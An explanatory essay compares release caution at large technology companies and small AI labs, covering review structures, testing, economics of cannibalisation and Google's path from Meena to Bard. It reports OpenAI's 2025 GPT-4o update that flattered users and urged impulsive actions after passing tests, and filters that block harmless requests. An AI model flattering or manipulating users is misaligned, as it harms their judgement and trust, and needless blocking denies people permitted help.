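# Company organisation and release caution in AI: large technology companies and small labs compared

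## From a trained model to a public release

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its best-known products are chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing enormous quantities of text. Large technology companies had the money, the data and much of the research needed to lead this market, but several entered it late. Google is the standard example. Its engineers Adiwardana and Luong presented Meena, a chatbot meant to converse about virtually anything, in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (January 2020). OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, only in February 2023.

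That made Google a late entrant, meaning a company that released a generative AI product well after its first successful rivals. The usual explanation is that managers and safety reviewers held the product back out of caution, but a company can also be late because its model is weak, because the new system has to fit into an existing product, because its managers disagree, or because the new product threatens a business that already makes money. Several of these can be true at once. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens between the end of a model's main training and its public release.

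### The steps of a release

After its main training run, a model can continue a piece of text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further to behave like one, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people or by other models. Then they have it answer many prompts, score each answer on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and adjust the model towards the answers that score well. How they weight those signals affects how the finished product behaves.

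OpenAI then tests each candidate model on sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation, has experienced staff talk to it at length, and checks how it handles malicious requests and subjects such as suicide. A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, gets further tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies tie these further tests to a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions.

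Go/no-go criteria are conditions a company sets in advance that a product must meet before release. Not every test is one of these criteria. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its tests for deception and hallucination (the invention of false facts) had mostly served to track progress, so a model could do badly on them and still be released.

Outside testing adds time before a release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that longer access may delay releases. The developer may also keep changing the model during those four weeks, in which case the public gets a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

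Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. One red team at Google completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for prompts that defeat the GPT-5.6 models' safeguards across many contexts. A thousand such chips would need about a month for that, and ten thousand about three days. A rich company can therefore use more chips to do some of its testing without delaying a release. It cannot speed up human experts in the same way, because they need time to think of an attack.

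The model is only one part of the product people use. Google, for example, adds safety filters, standing instructions and facts from its search engine. In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with fewer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests while engineers improve them. Anthropic accepted a more irritating product rather than wait for better filters, as another company might have done.

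Legal and privacy review runs alongside all this. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European code. When Google allowed its Gemini assistant to draw on personal data, it let users choose whether to connect each new source. Some legal duties start well before launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that California, New York and the EU all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of models that only their own staff use.

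Release review is the internal process for deciding whether a model or product may go to users. At Google it has two levels. A forum at Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, approves models, while other forums and a central group of risk experts handle the applications that run on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision in conventional risk management as a loop: assess the risk, add safeguards if it is too high, assess again, and release once it is acceptable.

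Reviewers can block or postpone a release that would have done more good than harm, or approve one that does more harm than good. OpenAI says it made the second mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. Some expert testers felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI relied on those results. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

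That small trial was a form of staged release, in which a company gives a system to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Google does something similar when it expands a product by language and region. Companies also monitor systems after release. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. The withdrawal began on Monday and took about a day. Approving a doubtful release is less risky for a company that can withdraw it than for one that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

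### Development delay, approval delay and governments

A release can be delayed at any of these steps. Development delay is time lost because the product does not yet work well enough for anyone to propose releasing it. Approval delay is time lost after the product works, while the company decides whether to release it. More engineers or better data may shorten development delay, but only a change in how the company makes decisions will shorten approval delay.

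Good evidence of development delay would include test results below a standard the company had written down beforehand, repeated retraining, and a product that still performs badly at launch. Good evidence of approval delay would include a prototype that employees already use, a dated proposal to release it, and a dated refusal. The most telling evidence would be the company launching nearly the same system two years after refusing it, because that would show that engineering had not caused the delay.

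Whether a product "works" depends on the standard the company sets. A chatbot that invents one answer in twenty is good enough for amusement but not for medical advice. A cautious company sets a higher standard and its engineers take longer to reach it, so the delay caused by caution looks like development time. One partial check is whether rivals released products with the same flaw. If they did, the standard was a choice, and at least part of the extra time should be counted as approval time.

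Public records seldom separate development time from approval time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Iteration is development and risk assessment is at least partly approval, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the six months went to each.

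The release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, is better documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records a 24-hour internal review before staff could use an early version widely, which they began doing on 24 February 2026. It also records the decision, public by 7 April, to give the model only to selected partners. Approval accounts for at most part of the six weeks between those dates, since Anthropic was still testing and the February version was an early one. The company also notes that its safety framework did not require the restriction, so the decision rested on its leaders' judgement.

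Published dates can sometimes show the maximum time a company spent preparing a model after its training data ends, even when they don't show the exact time. Anthropic puts the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, the point where its training data ends, at June 2026 and dates the system card 1 September. Any post-training, testing and deliberation after the cutoff therefore took at most three months.

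Companies also sometimes keep a model internal for reasons other than caution. Frontier companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. In the interview study, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and the advantages they mentioned included faster research. One participant thought companies would hold back a large model because it was uneconomical to run and because competitors could train their own models on its output. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing such commercial decisions from safety decisions.

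Which date counts as the release also matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends four for each model: the announcement, the start of access through the developer's own servers, the publication of the weights, if any, and the point at which a given user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and offered it online on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot's guidance recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them, so for most people the fourth date has not come. Documentation can also come out later than the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the model card it had promised to publish, although Google said it had tested the model beforehand. The date on a report is therefore weak evidence of when the testing took place.

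Governments can impose a third kind of delay. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). Anthropic had unveiled the models only days earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported the wider launch on 9 July, after a Commerce Department centre had evaluated the model.

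People dispute who caused those thirteen days of delay. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and maintained that companies decide the timing, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of CNBC's reporting. OpenAI objected publicly to the arrangement, but it also cited its own uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for a phased release, so it might well have started with a limited group anyway. Still, few companies would have felt free to refuse a government request two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so most of that time is better classified as government-imposed delay.

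### What "large" and "small" mean

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and some of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both were small when they built their first models and are large companies now. A claim that small labs release faster therefore needs a date, because the same company can count as a small lab in one year and a large company in another.

Comparing large companies with small labs requires a measure of size. Headcount is the obvious one, but its effect could go either way, because a company with more employees has more people who may object to a launch and more people to run the tests. Each layer of management may add another approval. A launch can also put existing revenue at risk. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, which a chatbot that answers questions directly might undercut. A start-up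 with no revenue doesn't face this risk, though it may have investors who want a launch soon.

A single fault can do more harm in a product with more users. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000 each week. It will occur about once a fortnight in a service with 50,000 users, but 5,000 times a week in one with 500 million, and newspapers will report some of those cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in 2025. The voice helper Google Assistant had over 500 million monthly users when Google's researchers were trying to put their chatbot into it. On this measure OpenAI had caught up with one of Google's biggest products within three years of launching ChatGPT, while it was still a far younger organisation with much less revenue to protect.

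Large companies can also contain small teams. Meena started as a side project of one engineer, Daniel De Freitas. His fellow researcher Noam Shazeer recalled in Business Insider (2023) that De Freitas "did not get a lot of headcount" and recruited colleagues to help in their spare working hours. The team could build quickly but needed the company's permission to release anything.

### How far to trust the accounts

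Shazeer's recollection also shows why insider accounts need caution. He and De Freitas left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot, and founded a competing company. Shazeer was that company's chief executive when he said that De Freitas had built something that "actually worked" while others failed. He may be right, but he stood to gain if people believed that the technology was ready and that Google was timid, which would mean the delay came entirely from the approval process.

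Spokespeople have the opposite interest. In the Wall Street Journal's March 2023 account, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Google spokesman stressed the big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that is safe for daily use. This explanation attributes the delay to development and responsibility, and spares the company from admitting that its managers misjudged the market. Executives looking back also have their own reputations to protect. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in February 2023 that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market, which made coming second seem less of a failure.

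Statements made before ChatGPT's success deserve more weight than later ones. When Google presented Meena in 2020, it said it would not release an external demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. Nichol, the co-founder of another chatbot company, quoted this explanation at the time. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so Google could not have been making excuses for losing to it. The statement is good evidence that safety was a real concern, but it does not show whether the model failed a fixed standard or managers simply preferred not to take the risk.

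A company's statements are more credible when they go against its interests. OpenAI's acknowledgement that it was wrong to launch the GPT-4o update is an example, although it came after the fault was plain to users and in a post that also promised improvements. System cards supply dates and test results that reporters rarely obtain, but the company that wants to sell the model writes them and chooses what to include. Public information is most limited for models that companies use only internally. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies have become more open about public releases in recent years, while outsiders know far less about how they decide to start using a new model internally.

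## Why a large company might release later than a small one

A release review can err by holding back a good release or by letting a harmful one through. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's errors depend on how it arranges its decision-makers as well as on their judgement. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with what they called a polyarchy, in which any one person's approval is enough. A start-up engineer who has to persuade only one of several founders works in something like a polyarchy, while an engineer at a large company who needs the product managers, the lawyers and the safety team to agree works in a hierarchy.

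### How many reviewers must agree

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, model the general case, in which n reviewers each approve a project with probability p and it goes ahead if at least k approve. The chance of approval is pⁿ if all n must agree and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if one is enough. Reviewers have some skill, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones.

Suppose 80% of proposals are good, and each reviewer independently approves a good release with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If a good release gains 1 and a bad one loses L, the average value of a proposal is 0.8 times the chance of approving a good release, minus 0.2 × L times the chance of approving a bad one. The last three columns give that value for 100 proposals.

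| Who must approve | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Value if L = 1 | Value if L = 2 | Value if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.8 | 53.6 | −51.5 |
| A single reviewer | 90% | 30% | 66.0 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% | 57.8 | 57.2 | 52.9 |

Of these rules, requiring approval from any one of three reviewers is best when L is below about 1.1, using a single reviewer is best from there up to about 2.5, and requiring approval from all three is best above that. Requiring all three to approve blocks 27% of good releases, although each reviewer wrongly rejects only 10% of them.

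A company with a valued brand has a high L. If a start-up's chatbot insults people, the start-up loses a little-known product. If a famous company's chatbot does, customers may trust its other products less and regulators may take an interest. Suppose a good chatbot is worth the same to both companies, but the loss from a bad one is 1 for the start-up and 10 for the famous company. The start-up should then require one person's approval before release, and the famous company should require three. The famous company will therefore release some good products late, even if nobody there is timid or misjudges the odds.

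That calculation counts only the company's own losses. For both companies, it leaves out harm to people who neither sue nor stop using the product, so a quick release may be in a start-up's interest even if it is bad for everyone else.

The right amount of checking depends on the share of proposals that are good as well as on L. If only half are good, the two thresholds fall to about 0.28 and 0.63, so a company whose prototypes are still unreliable has reason to check more even when a bad release would do it little harm. Sah and Stiglitz note that waiting can also reduce a project's value because of what competitors do, as in a patent race, and that a hierarchy loses the most this way because its reviewers work one after another. ChatGPT's success made waiting more harmful for every late entrant, so a company that relaxed its reviews afterwards may have been right both to relax them then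 and to have been stricter before.

A two-of-three majority approves 97.2% of good releases and 21.6% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. If the number of reviews doesn't matter, it is the best of the four rules for any L between about 0.24 and 5.1. In practice the number does matter, and a committee whose members all review everything needs three reviews per proposal. A hierarchy can stop at the first refusal, so it needs an average of 2.4 in this example, while a polyarchy can stop at the first approval and needs an average of 1.3.

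Majority voting also has a practical problem. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all the reviewers judge the same question, but in a company the privacy lawyer and the biological weapons expert judge different ones, and two lawyers should not be able to outvote the weapons expert on weapons. So each specialist tends to get a veto. Suppose a bad release has one flaw that only one of three specialists can see, and that specialist misses it 30% of the time. The other two treat the release as good, and each approves it 90% of the time, so the chance that it passes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%. The company still blocks 27% of its good releases, as in the strict hierarchy, but it lets through nine times as many bad ones.

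Shared blind spots also make extra reviewers less useful, so adding reviewers is worth the delay only if they look at something the others don't. Suppose that a fifth of bad releases contain a flaw that no reviewer knows to look for, and that each reviewer independently passes one in eight of the rest. Each reviewer still approves 30% of bad releases, as before. But all three now approve just over 20% of them instead of 2.7%, and a hundred more reviewers with the same training would not get the figure below 20%. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have passed one more formal test too, since only some of the expert testers had noticed anything odd.

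### Waiting for a decision

Review also takes time, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. For a simple queue, in which proposals arrive at random and one team reviews them in turn, the standard formula for the average time from submission to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a team can review 10 proposals a week and 5 arrive each week, the average is 0.2 weeks, or one working day. If 9 arrive, it is a week. The review itself takes a tenth of a week on average in both cases, and the rest is waiting.

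A manager who keeps reviewers busy 90% of the time may therefore look efficient while making every product team wait. Returning proposals for changes lengthens the wait, because the team has to review them again. Suppose 8 new proposals arrive each week and the team returns a fifth of all the proposals it reviews. The returned proposals bring total arrivals to 10 a week, which is the most the team can review, and the queue grows without limit. If the team had decided each proposal on first review, the average time to a decision would have been half a week. A large company with dozens of product teams and one central review group can easily get into this position, whereas a laboratory with one product can't.

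A working review queue delays a product by days or weeks, but three years passed between Google's presentation of Meena and its announcement of Bard. Queueing alone can't account for that, so either someone with authority kept refusing to approve a release or the cause lay outside the review process.

### What software teams report about outside approval

Most of this is arithmetic on invented numbers. The closest large body of research on whether approval by outsiders slows releases and prevents faults is about ordinary software. It comes from DORA, a research team now part of Google Cloud, which rents out computing.

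DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. About a quarter of them worked at companies with 10,000 or more employees. DORA asked how often their teams release software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a fault that needs repair, and how long repairs take. It used the answers to sort teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. Low performers typically released software between once a month and once every six months, while elite teams released several times a day.

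Respondents whose company required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer faulty changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals could cause faults by slowing a team down, so that it saves up changes and releases them in bigger batches, which go wrong more often. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

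DORA uses all four answers to define a low performer, so the 2.6 figure doesn't measure speed alone. One sentence in the 2019 report implies that DORA's earlier research linked heavy approval to fewer failures. That looks like a mistake, because DORA soon afterwards cites the same research as consistent with its new result. Kosli, a software vendor, also quotes the DORA researchers' 2018 book *Accelerate* as finding no correlation between outside approval and failure rates.

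A more serious weakness is that everyone answered at one point in time. DORA observes that companies often respond to faulty releases by adding approvals. Some teams may therefore have an approval board because their software kept failing, rather than the reverse, and it is hard to tell which from a survey like this. DORA's evidence doesn't fully support its advice to abolish outside approval of individual changes.

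Other studies offer weaker support for a similar conclusion. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that good change management is associated with more reliable services, but finds no such benefit from sending every change to a board regardless of risk. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that Britain's financial regulator found that firms with frequent releases made more successful changes. On balance, the evidence is against requiring board approval for every change, but not against review itself.

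How much of this applies to an AI model depends on what the company is releasing. DORA's argument about batches probably applies to frequent small updates to a chatbot's filters or standing instructions. These are fairly similar to typical software changes, which are small, usually reveal their faults through an outage or a broken feature, and are ones engineers can undo in minutes. A new frontier model is by nature one very large batch, and its worst effects may not look like faults. By DORA's measures, a model is working normally when it helps someone write malicious software or flatters a user into a bad decision. The company also can't undo the release if it has published the weights.

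The reviewers also differ. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. That criticism fits a committee reading a form better than a red team, which attacks the model itself. DORA also keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade time to market against business risk, and whether to launch a company's first public chatbot is one of those decisions. The research is better evidence against making every minor AI update wait for a committee than against a serious review of a new model.

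DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse than smaller ones. It suggested two likely reasons, heavy approval processes and tightly connected software systems, in which a change to one part disturbs others. A company with such systems would still be slow even if it had no reviewers.

### A profit to protect

A company may also hesitate because the new product would take customers from the old one. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) shows why a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80, at which it sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to $10, the monopolist's best price falls to $55, it sells 45 units, and its profit rises to $2,025.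 The invention adds only $1,625 because the monopolist was already earning $400.

An outside inventor has no old profit to replace. If many firms compete to sell the same product at $60 and make no profit, the inventor can license the invention to them for $45 a unit. They then sell 45 units at $55, and the inventor collects the whole $2,025. Economists later named the difference between the outsider's gain and the monopolist's the replacement effect. The effect is proportionally larger for smaller inventions. If the cost falls only to $40, the outsider gains $800 and the monopolist $500. The outsider's incentive is then 60% larger, compared with 25% for the bigger invention.

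Arrow's argument fits Google and its search advertising imperfectly, because he assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Once OpenAI could launch a chatbot, Google risked losing search customers whether or not it launched its own, which gave it a reason to hurry. Arrow also studied cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas a chatbot is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, finds that in one case involving a new product, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if the new product is better than the old one, and the weaker incentive otherwise. A chatbot that invented facts was arguably worse than a search engine for many questions, so Google would have had the weaker incentive until the models improved.

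*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), the draft of an article published in 2017, estimates how these forces balanced among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established makers had lower costs than newcomers and good reason to act before them, yet they adopted new technology later. Igami estimated that fear of cannibalisation, meaning that the new product would take sales from the old one, could explain at least 51% of the difference in timing. The estimate comes from a model of how the firms compete, and the disk drive market differs from the chatbot market, but it shows that the effect can be large even when rivals are free to enter.

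A delay caused by approval should depend on how dangerous or embarrassing the product is, whereas Arrow's argument implies that it depends on how much the product threatens the company's existing revenue. On Arrow's account, a company would readily release a risky product in a market where it earns little, but hold back an equally risky one that competes with its main business. It would also release sooner once a rival began taking its customers anyway, even if the product had become no safer. This speed-up is a weaker test of Arrow's argument than differences between products within one company, because a cautious company would also lose more by waiting once a rival had succeeded.

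Large companies, by contrast, have an advantage in research. Arrow observed that a corporation with many small projects can insure itself, since one failure hardly affects its total revenue. He also noted that employees take knowledge with them when they change firms. A large company may therefore pay for research, hesitate to sell the result, and lose researchers who leave to sell something similar. This is roughly what happened with Meena.

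### Skills and structures from the previous product

A company may want to release a new product, have permission to do so and still be unable to make it work. Neither caution nor fear for profits explains this, but *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers an explanation. It distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which it calls architectural knowledge. Its example is a maker of large ceiling fans. The maker already knows most of what a portable fan requires, because the motor, blade and controls are of the same kinds. But these parts affect one another differently when they are small, close together and in the room with the user, so some of what the maker knows is wrong for the portable fan.

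A company's structure preserves the old knowledge. The motor team and the blade team meet every week because their parts used to affect each other. Engineers learn to ignore information that never mattered before and to try the solutions that worked last time. These habits save time while the product's basic design is stable. When the design changes, the teams may keep talking to the usual people about the wrong things, and the company may notice only after the product fails. It then has to find out which habits to drop, whereas a new company can organise itself around the new design from the start.

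Xerox had invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA also had the science. Its engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior technology. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with radios that used technology licensed from RCA.

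Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. They gathered data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. The industry went through four changes of product architecture, and each time a new entrant took the lead. But they chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of established firms in trouble, so their findings can't show how often such firms fail in general.

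Adding a large language model to an older digital assistant looks like a case of this kind. The company keeps its speech recognition, apps and servers, but it has to connect them in a new way, and the teams that own them report to different managers. The fit is imperfect because the language model is itself a new kind of component. Henderson and Clark call a change in both components and their connections radical, and they think established firms recognise radical changes more easily.

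Their theory predicts that a large company will make false starts, build good components but combine them into a clumsy product, and reorganise before the product works. Most of the delay would come from development, and it would continue after the chief executive had ordered a launch. If approval were the main obstacle, a working product should appear soon after the company approved its release.

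### Customers who want something else

Some projects never get far enough for a reviewer to refuse them. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, also studied disk drives and concluded that well-run companies lost their lead because their most powerful customers shaped where the money went. Managers support projects those customers ask for, so a simpler technology that is useful only in a small new market gets too few people and too little money. Christensen and Bower argue that because technology can improve faster than customers' needs grow, the simpler product can eventually become good enough for the main market, and the newcomers who make it then overtake the established firms.

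Early chatbots fit the first half of this account. They were entertaining but unreliable, and advertisers, who pay for search, had no obvious use for them. Meena's shortage of staff, as Shazeer recalled it, is what Christensen and Bower would expect. It came before anyone asked to release the chatbot, so the need for approval can't explain it. Company records of small budgets, part-time teams and rejected requests for staff would support Christensen and Bower's account. Under the approval explanation, a company could fund a project generously for years and then refuse to launch it.

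The evidence for the broader theory of disruption that Christensen built on this work is mixed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have published few quantitative tests of the theory and that those tests don't confirm it. They suggest that complete disruptions are rare and that most managers respond effectively to the threat. Christensen replied that the statistical measures were too blunt and that detailed case studies do support the theory. A late response can also be deliberate. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, models an established firm that chooses when to switch technologies, and finds that a newcomer's choice of when to enter can lead the firm to postpone the switch or never make it. A large company that starts late therefore isn't bound to lose, and its managers may have seen the newcomer coming.

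## Google: a chatbot held back, then hurried out

Google worked on a general chatbot for years before ChatGPT appeared. The dates of its research papers, demonstrations and refusals to release the chatbot give a rough idea of how much of the delay came from the approval process.

### From Meena to Bard

Google's engineers trained Meena on 40 billion words of public conversation from social media. They asked people to judge whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the percentages of replies that met each criterion. Meena scored 79%, the next best chatbot 56% and humans 86%. A chatbot can score well on this measure while inventing facts or insulting people, so the result was weak evidence of Meena's safety.

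The team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, a text generator that it shared with researchers before the public. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, whom Fox Business quotes. Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. They include a promise that AI tools will be "built and tested for safety", but the promise doesn't define a passing standard, so Meena may have failed a test or an executive may just have been uneasy about it. Some employees also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into producing messages supporting Hitler in 2016.

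Noam Shazeer then joined Daniel De Freitas on the project. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. The two men also tried to get it into Google Assistant. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives did not hold a public demonstration.

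In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied having fired her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In May 2021 Pichai played two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but he did not let the public use the program. LaMDA answered questions in them as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Staff had prepared the recordings only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

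De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021. Pichai had personally asked them to stay, without promising that Google would release the chatbot.

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient. He said that the company dropped the plan after his conclusions began causing controversy inside Google. His account needs corroboration, because Google fired him that year for publishing his conversations with LaMDA and because the account gives him a large part in the decision. In August 2022, Google gave users limited access to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered structured scenarios instead of open conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

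OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About a week after it took off, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its lead to less cautious rivals. Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, defended the slower approach. By the end of the year, Google had declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). It announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and the day before a Microsoft event about its new Bing chatbot. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

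When Google announced Bard, its promotional material contained an error that anyone at the company could have caught with a search. The chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became news.

### Why Google waited

Google publicly attributed its caution to the gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. That reasonably explains why LaMDA had not been released to the general public by 2021. It doesn't explain why Google refused a limited release to researchers in 2020, which is the clearest approval delay in its record. Researchers didn't need the prototype to be reliable, because they would have been looking for its faults, and Google could have chosen who took part and ended the trial at any time.

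There is also good evidence of development delay. Google's LaMDA paper (Thoppilan et al., January 2022) measured the chatbot's safety and its groundedness, meaning how well outside sources supported its factual statements. Further training improved both, but neither reached human levels. These results predate ChatGPT by ten months, but they don't show whether LaMDA was good enough to release, since human performance is a demanding standard and Google has since released many chatbots that make mistakes.

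Events between December 2022 and February 2023 suggest that Google changed its standard for release more than it changed the product. At the staff meeting, Dean said it was "super important we get this right" and criticised rival systems that invent an answer when they are unsure. About eight weeks later Google announced Bard, which was based in part on the technology behind LaMDA and still invented answers. The company explained that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. So at least the last part of the wait was approval delay, and it ended because Google, facing a competitor, had more to lose by waiting.

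Fear for the search business could mean worrying that a bad chatbot might make people trust Google's search results less, or that a good one might answer their questions without showing them any advertisements. Making the chatbot more accurate reduces the first risk but increases the second.

There is strong evidence that Google worried about trust. Pichai and Dean told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could damage the reputation of Google's other products, and that a start-up had less to lose. Nemade, who had left Google by then, said in *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a commentary in TheWrap from ChatGPT's first weeks, that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". This concern gave Google reason to require more approvals than a start-up would.

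The case that Google held the chatbot back to protect its advertising is weaker. Current and former employees told reporters that executives worried about the risk to both the company's reputation and its search advertising, but they did not describe anyone refusing a launch because the chatbot was too good. TheWrap argues that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation, and quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who thought Google did not want to answer every question directly, but Levie was inferring this motive from the business model. Google had also been demonstrating search tools with AI-written answers internally since early 2022, which would be odd if it were determined to keep such answers from its users. Executives were just as reluctant to release the chatbot through Google Assistant, which had less advertising to lose because people mostly used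 it for things like the weather and their calendars. This doesn't rule the motive out, though, because a cleverer Assistant might have taken questions away from search.

At the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, Pichai credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first and said that Google would probably have launched its own a few months later anyway. He thought Google's chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. That reason concerns Google's reputation as well as the chatbot's quality, since people might have accepted the same chatbot from an unknown company. If he is right about the timing, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by only a few months, and most of the three-year wait had already passed when OpenAI released it.

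Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and worked on LaMDA before leaving Google in 2022, remembers it differently. He has described LaMDA as ChatGPT before ChatGPT and said he was frustrated that Google wouldn't launch it. He now runs Microsoft's AI division, which competes with Google. Lemoine went further and predicted that LaMDA would "smoke ChatGPT" if Google ever released it. Bard was a rough test of that prediction. Google moved it from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, less than two months after opening it to the public, which would be surprising if LaMDA had been well ahead.

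Concerns about safety and reputation probably explain why nobody outside Google could try the chatbot in 2020 and 2021, and its unreliability explains much of why it was not yet a product. Concern about advertising may have made executives more willing to accept these reasons. Shazeer and De Freitas were right that management stopped them, but that doesn't show that Google had a finished rival to ChatGPT that only needed approval.

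### What changed after ChatGPT

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Pichai said combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as Fortune (2023) reported. Until then Google had divided its researchers and computing power between two laboratories with overlapping aims. A merger can bring those resources together, but it does not make a release committee less strict. Google's main structural response to ChatGPT therefore suggests that its leaders thought slow development was at least part of the problem.

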